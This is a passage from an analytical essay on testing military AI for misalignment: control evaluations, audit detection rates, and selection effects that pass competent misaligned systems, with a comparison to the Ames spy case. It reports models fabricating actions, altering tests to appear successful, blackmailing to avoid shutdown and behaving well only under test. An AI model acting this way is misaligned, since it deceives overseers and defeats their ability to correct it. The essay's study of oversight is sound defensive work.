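- secretly passes information to outsiders
- games a measure
- secretly gains access to restricted tools
- lies about facts or its own actions

For governability, they would add control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards would contain the model even if it were misaligned. CNAS recommends the same kind of exercise, with a red team that has whatever access the model would have, such as the ability to send email or change code. For the convoy drone's planner, the red team could write the orders a hostile planner might give and see whether the monitors or the soldiers stop them.

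Pistillo and Stix would run both kinds of test first in developmental testing, where engineers can control the conditions, and repeat them in operational testing. The operational tests would begin with unclassified material and low-stakes work, such as automating documents, and move gradually to more sensitive jobs. If a monitor flagged something suspicious, testers would record the situation and send it back to the developmental team, which could simulate thousands of ways it could continue. If the planner gave one strange order during an exercise, for example, the simulations could show what it would have done with more time or authority.

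Before testing begins, the agency would write its pass criteria into the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, the document that sets out a program's tests. The criteria would include acceptable failure rates, the number of tests, and the access, time and resources that testers need. The agency would also consider what led a model to scheme. For some jobs, it might tolerate a model that schemes after testers have given it a bad goal and urged it on, but not one that schemes unprompted. For warfighting, the acceptable rate could be zero. Pistillo and Stix concede that researchers can't yet set a precise threshold, so the agency would use the rates mainly to reject clearly unacceptable models.

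They also suggest that, before any new guidance appears, officials could make acceptable results on these tests a condition of production contracts. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with four leading AI companies were prototype agreements, flexible contracts that can lead to a larger production contract. Apollo runs such evaluations, so it would benefit if the Pentagon required them, but the condition would also work if government testers ran them.

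One of CNAS's warnings makes it harder to choose pass criteria. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can sometimes find a plan to deceive in that reasoning. If the Pentagon rejects every model whose reasoning contains such a plan, developers have an incentive to train models not to write such plans down, which may hide the problem without fixing it. I think testers should base pass rates on what a model does and use its reasoning to decide what to investigate, though a clearly stated plan to sabotage a mission would be hard to ignore.

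### Access, staff and a clean result

The 2025 exercise suggests that auditors need the weights, the training data or both. CNAS proposes cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove claims about its training without handing over everything. These methods would help against false claims, but auditors would have to know what to ask. For example, proof that the convoy drone trained on a million escort missions would not reveal that every mission lasted ten minutes.

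The hours look affordable. The British blue team spent 240 person-hours on its five models, or 48 per model, not counting preparation. At that rate, auditing the 32 new versions that eight companies might release in a year would take

$$32 \times 48 = 1{,}536 \text{ person-hours},$$

which is less than one person's working year. But that team misclassified three of its five models, so the Pentagon would need better methods and more skilled auditors as well as time. CNAS recommends treating alignment as its own field of expertise in government, clearing outside experts in advance so that agencies can call on them quickly, and supporting independent evaluators, since different evaluators catch different faults.

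Even skilled auditors can't certify that a model has no hidden goal. Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers, told VentureBeat that there is "some assurance" if the best auditors fail to find one. Pistillo and Stix know of no test that can guarantee a model will behave as intended, and they compare their proposal to a background check.

How much assurance a clean result gives depends on how often audits succeed. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an audit would find it with probability $r$ and never accuses an innocent model. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is

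$$\frac{0.10\,(1 - r)}{0.10\,(1 - r) + 0.90}.$$

If an audit detects hidden goals at AuditBench's average rate for its hardest models, 22.2 percent, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden goal only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. At 58 percent, the rate for AuditBench's best tool, the chance falls to about 4.5 percent. An audit that found 90 percent of hidden goals would lower it to about 1.1 percent.

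Repeating the same audit helps less than it might seem to, because an auditor who overlooks a possibility once may overlook it every time. The success rates also come from audits for goals that researchers had planted, so they could check whether the auditors were right. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a goal that arose by accident, so a military tester doesn't know what value of $r$ to use.

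## Whether caution removes faulty systems and passes misaligned ones

Ordinary tests eliminate many candidate systems before anyone audits the rest for hidden goals. These tests are good at finding weak sensors and software bugs, but much worse at finding a competent system with the wrong goal. A careful military could therefore end up with few faulty weapons but nearly all the misaligned ones that contractors offered it. This is an inference from the evidence on testing, and nobody has measured the effect in real weapons programs.

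As a hypothetical example, suppose contractors offer 1,000 systems, of which 200 are faulty, 20 are competent but misaligned, and 780 are sound. Testers reject 90 percent of the faulty systems and, by mistake, 5 percent of the sound ones. The misaligned systems behave just like sound ones in the tests, so testers reject 5 percent of those too.

| | Offered | Rejected | Fielded |
|---|---|---|---|
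| Faulty | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Misaligned | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Sound | 780 | 39 | 741 |

Misaligned systems rise from 9 percent of the bad systems (20 of 220) to 49 percent (19 of 39), because their number falls by only one while the number of other bad systems falls from 200 to 20.

Testing is worthwhile even though 49 percent of the bad systems that pass are misaligned, because it cuts the number of bad systems from 220 to 39. If careless testers had caught only half of the faulty systems, the misaligned share would be just 16 percent, but troops would have 100 faulty weapons instead of 20. The argument is about where to put further effort. If testers improved until they caught 99 percent of the faulty systems, two faulty and 19 misaligned ones would remain, and more testing of the same kind could achieve very little.

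This matters more if misaligned systems do more harm than faulty ones. The original tests prevent 82 percent of the harm if a misaligned system does as much harm as a faulty one, but only about 48 percent if it does ten times as much.

### What the 5 percent decides

Let $F$ and $M$ be the numbers of faulty and misaligned systems offered, and $r_F$ and $r_M$ the shares of each that testers reject. Among the fielded systems, the ratio of misaligned to faulty is

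$$\frac{M}{F} \cdot \frac{1 - r_M}{1 - r_F} = \frac{20}{200} \cdot \frac{0.95}{0.10} = 0.95.$$

If testers were equally good at catching both kinds, the ratio would stay at 0.1 and there would be no selection effect. These are the results for other values of $r_M$, with everything else unchanged:

| Misaligned systems rejected | Misaligned systems fielded | Share of bad systems fielded | Share of all systems fielded |
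|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 49% | 2.4% |
| 22% | About 16 | 44% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10 | 33% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 2 | 9% | 0.3% |

In this example, testers reject about 22 percent of the systems that are not misaligned. Misaligned systems will therefore make up a smaller share of fielded systems than of tested ones only if testers catch more than about 22 percent of them. AuditBench's investigator found about that share of the planted behaviors in its hardest models.

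A misaligned system's true failure rate could also be lower than a sound system's. The convoy drone that spared enemy scouts stopped 95 percent of attackers, while a sound drone stopped 90 percent. If the requirement were 92 percent, testers would reject the sound drone and pass the one that put more crews in danger.

Testers could add a stricter test for misalignment, but it would also reject more sound systems. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this trade-off with polygraphs, which record reactions such as heart rate that examiners use to judge whether someone is lying. Its example assumes 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence on polygraphs supports. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Reducing that number to 39 would let eight spies pass.

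If testers applied an alignment test with the same error rates to the 780 systems that survived the ordinary tests, the strict setting would reject about 15 of the 19 misaligned systems and about 119 of the 741 sound ones. The lenient setting would reject about four misaligned systems and three sound ones. Rejecting eight sound weapons for each misaligned one might be worth it, but a program office that doesn't know whether it has any misaligned systems has a strong reason to choose the lenient setting. Doctors can often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council notes that polygraph examiners have no such follow-up test. Alignment auditors don't have one at present either.

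### If early misalignment is clumsy

The calculation assumes that the misaligned systems are competent enough to pass, but early ones may not be. Browne and Bailey expect their proposed alignment gate to catch obvious cases, though they concede that complete assurance is arguably impossible.

Developers have caught some models behaving badly. CNAS reports that in test conversations resembling real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes made up facts and citations and claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a coding task so that it appeared to have succeeded. In a contrived experiment in 2025, leading models regularly blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down.

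If half of the 20 misaligned systems are that clumsy and testers catch 90 percent of the clumsy ones, one clumsy system and nine or ten competent ones will reach the field. The total falls from 19 to about 10 or 11, but the competent ones are as hard to catch as before.

The nine rejected systems may also come back, because a contractor whose system fails a trial will usually retrain it and submit it again. If the retraining corrects the goal in six of them but teaches the other three to misbehave only outside the tests, the total rises back to 13 or 14. These numbers are also invented, but CNAS warns that well-intentioned efforts to train out bad behavior can entrench it. It describes research in which developers told models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still cheated on the tasks, but they were less likely to develop other kinds of misbehavior, and developers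 could then deal with the cheating through instructions. A buyer should therefore ask how a contractor fixed a fault, as well as whether the system now passes.

### More time, and pressure to use less of it

Fielding a system slowly gives people more time to notice that it has the wrong goal. If each of the 19 misaligned systems has a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, about 14 will still be undiscovered after three years. Browne and Bailey accept that extensive testing can delay a weapon and raise its cost, because an AI failure in combat could be far worse. The extra time also lets researchers develop better audits, which testers could use on systems already in service.

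But the 10 percent is an assumption. The true figure may be close to zero for a system like the hunting drone if its unit flies only short escorts under constant attack.

Competition also makes slow fielding less likely. CNAS points out that AI companies' valuations depend heavily on visible signs that their models are the best, so they find it hard to justify moving scarce staff and computing power to alignment. The Pentagon has cut its testing staff and allowed officials to waive many testing rules. According to Air University, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to define "deployment velocity metrics" for its priority projects and report on them at least monthly. He said these would become the benchmarks for other programs. For a manager who has to show higher velocity every month, finding a hidden goal would not improve that measure and would probably delay the project.

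### Limits on authority

Restricting what a system can do is the most convincing reply, because it reduces the harm from all 19 misaligned systems without anyone having to identify them. CNAS says organizations generally do this already by giving AI systems that analyze intelligence only some of the data, not letting planning systems carry out their own plans, and keeping cyber systems in isolated environments under human oversight.

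However, CNAS also says that pressure to relax these limits is growing as the systems improve. An analysis system is more useful if it can see more data, and a planner is more useful if it can send orders directly. Use can also grow quickly. War on the Rocks reports that Maven's managers have claimed 5,000 targets in a day, up from about 1,000 on the first day of the Iran campaign.

Suppose the harm a misaligned system can do is proportional to its authority. The tests removed one of the 20 misaligned systems, so the other 19 can do as much harm as the original 20 if commanders widen their authority by

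$$\frac{1}{0.95} - 1 \approx 5.3\%.$$

If commanders respond to good test results by giving every system 10 percent more authority, the military faces more potential harm from misalignment than if it had skipped the tests and kept the old limits. It still faces far less harm from faulty systems.

The effect grows if systems with clean records keep gaining authority. Suppose commanders double each system's authority every year that nothing goes wrong. After three years, users have found five of the 19 misaligned systems, but each of the remaining 14 has eight times its original authority. Together they can do about six times as much harm as the 19 could at the start.

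When a system does well on easy jobs, that is good evidence that its sensors work, but it could still have a wrong goal that those jobs never bring out. Commanders could require a control evaluation before widening a system's authority, and they should be slowest to widen it where they couldn't reverse a mistake. CNAS singles out models that could copy themselves to outside computers, and models that help train their successors and might pass on their faults.

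### Spies who passed the checks

The military already has safeguards against competent people who secretly work for another side. A background investigation examines a person's past before the government trusts them with secrets. Continuous vetting then automatically checks criminal, financial and other records while they hold a clearance. For the most dangerous work, such as handling nuclear weapons, the two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present, each able to recognize if the other does something wrong.

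Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed several such checks. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that he passed a polygraph and a background investigation when he joined full-time in 1962. Those results may well have been correct, because he didn't start selling secrets to the Soviet Union until April 1985, and entry checks can't find an aim that a person hasn't yet formed. The hunting drone's goal, however, was already wrong when it reached the testers.

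In 1985 and 1986, the CIA lost more than 20 operations to the Soviets. The agency first suspected that the Soviets had broken into its communications, and a senior official concluded that problems within each case could explain its loss. The Soviets encouraged this view by spreading stories that CIA officers had been careless. The agency was looking for malfunctions, but the main cause was a person with the wrong aim. A presidential advisory board that studied another spy in 1986 wrote that the division concerned could not "think the unthinkable", that one of its officers might be a spy.

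Ames took another polygraph in May 1986. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him, but he explained the reaction away and passed. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. An investigator found no mortgage on the house, and the Treasury reported three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month course, and nobody took over the work.

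In April 1991, Ames showed signs of deception when a polygraph examiner asked about foreign contacts. Four days later, he passed with a different examiner. Neither examiner had used the results of a new background investigation, in which colleagues had described his spending. The pass made investigators less suspicious, and that fall they put the inquiry on hold. The National Research Council warns more generally that trust in a weak test can lead people to relax other precautions. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that even when a new joint investigation put Ames at the top of a list of 29 employees, investigators didn't ask for his financial records for ten months. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, nearly nine years after he began spying.

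Ames doesn't fit the selection argument perfectly. He drank heavily and did mediocre work for much of the time he was spying, and his best appraisals came before he started. The CIA still kept giving him access to secrets, and in 1993 a change to its computer system gave him more, although he was already under suspicion.

Other spies have lasted a long time. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offenses. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, three-quarters passed information before the authorities stopped them. John Walker, a Navy radioman arrested in 1985, had spied for 20 years. The study can't show what share of spies vetting catches, because it includes only the known ones.

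### What vetting relies on

Investigators eventually focused on Ames because of his money. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, about four times his take-home pay. Automatic financial checks might have flagged him much sooner, since one of the three transactions the Treasury reported dated from 1985. But this clue is often missing even among human spies, as 68 percent of Herbig's recent group received no payment. An AI system has no salary to compare with its spending. A misaligned language model might still collect something useful to it, such as passwords or access to outside computers, which CNAS names as possible signs of a model quietly seeking power. Monitors can look for those, but the hunting drone collects nothing for them to find.

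Vetting also relies on people who have known someone for years. One of Ames's subordinates in Rome suspected he wasn't reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official. She checked the office database and found she was right, but she didn't tell a senior manager. If a developer replaces its model every three months, nobody will have worked with any version for long. The training record could partly make up for this, and it may be more complete than anyone's memory of a colleague.

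Fear of getting caught also matters. Ames later said that he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. Several examiners said he passed his polygraphs because overly friendly questioning left him with too little fear of detection. The prospect of a test can't deter a drone that has no concept of a test. A language model that recognizes tests may behave well during them, but this is of little use unless it also behaves well outside them.

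Testers have some advantages over people who vet employees. They can give a model the same decision 10,000 times, change one detail, and examine its internal activity. The CIA could not rerun Ames's career with and without the offer of money. But copies of one misaligned model could work in hundreds of offices at once, while Ames could do only one job at a time.

Copying also undermines the two-person rule. Suppose one person in 1,000 would sabotage a weapon. If the military picks two people independently, the chance that both would do so is

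$$0.001^2 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. If it uses two copies of the same model, and one model in 1,000 is misaligned, the chance stays at one in 1,000, because both copies have the same goal. CNAS therefore suggests that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. It adds that this works only if the second model is nearly as capable as the first. The real chance of a shared fault would probably lie somewhere between those two figures, since companies that train on similar text with similar methods may produce models that go wrong in similar ways.
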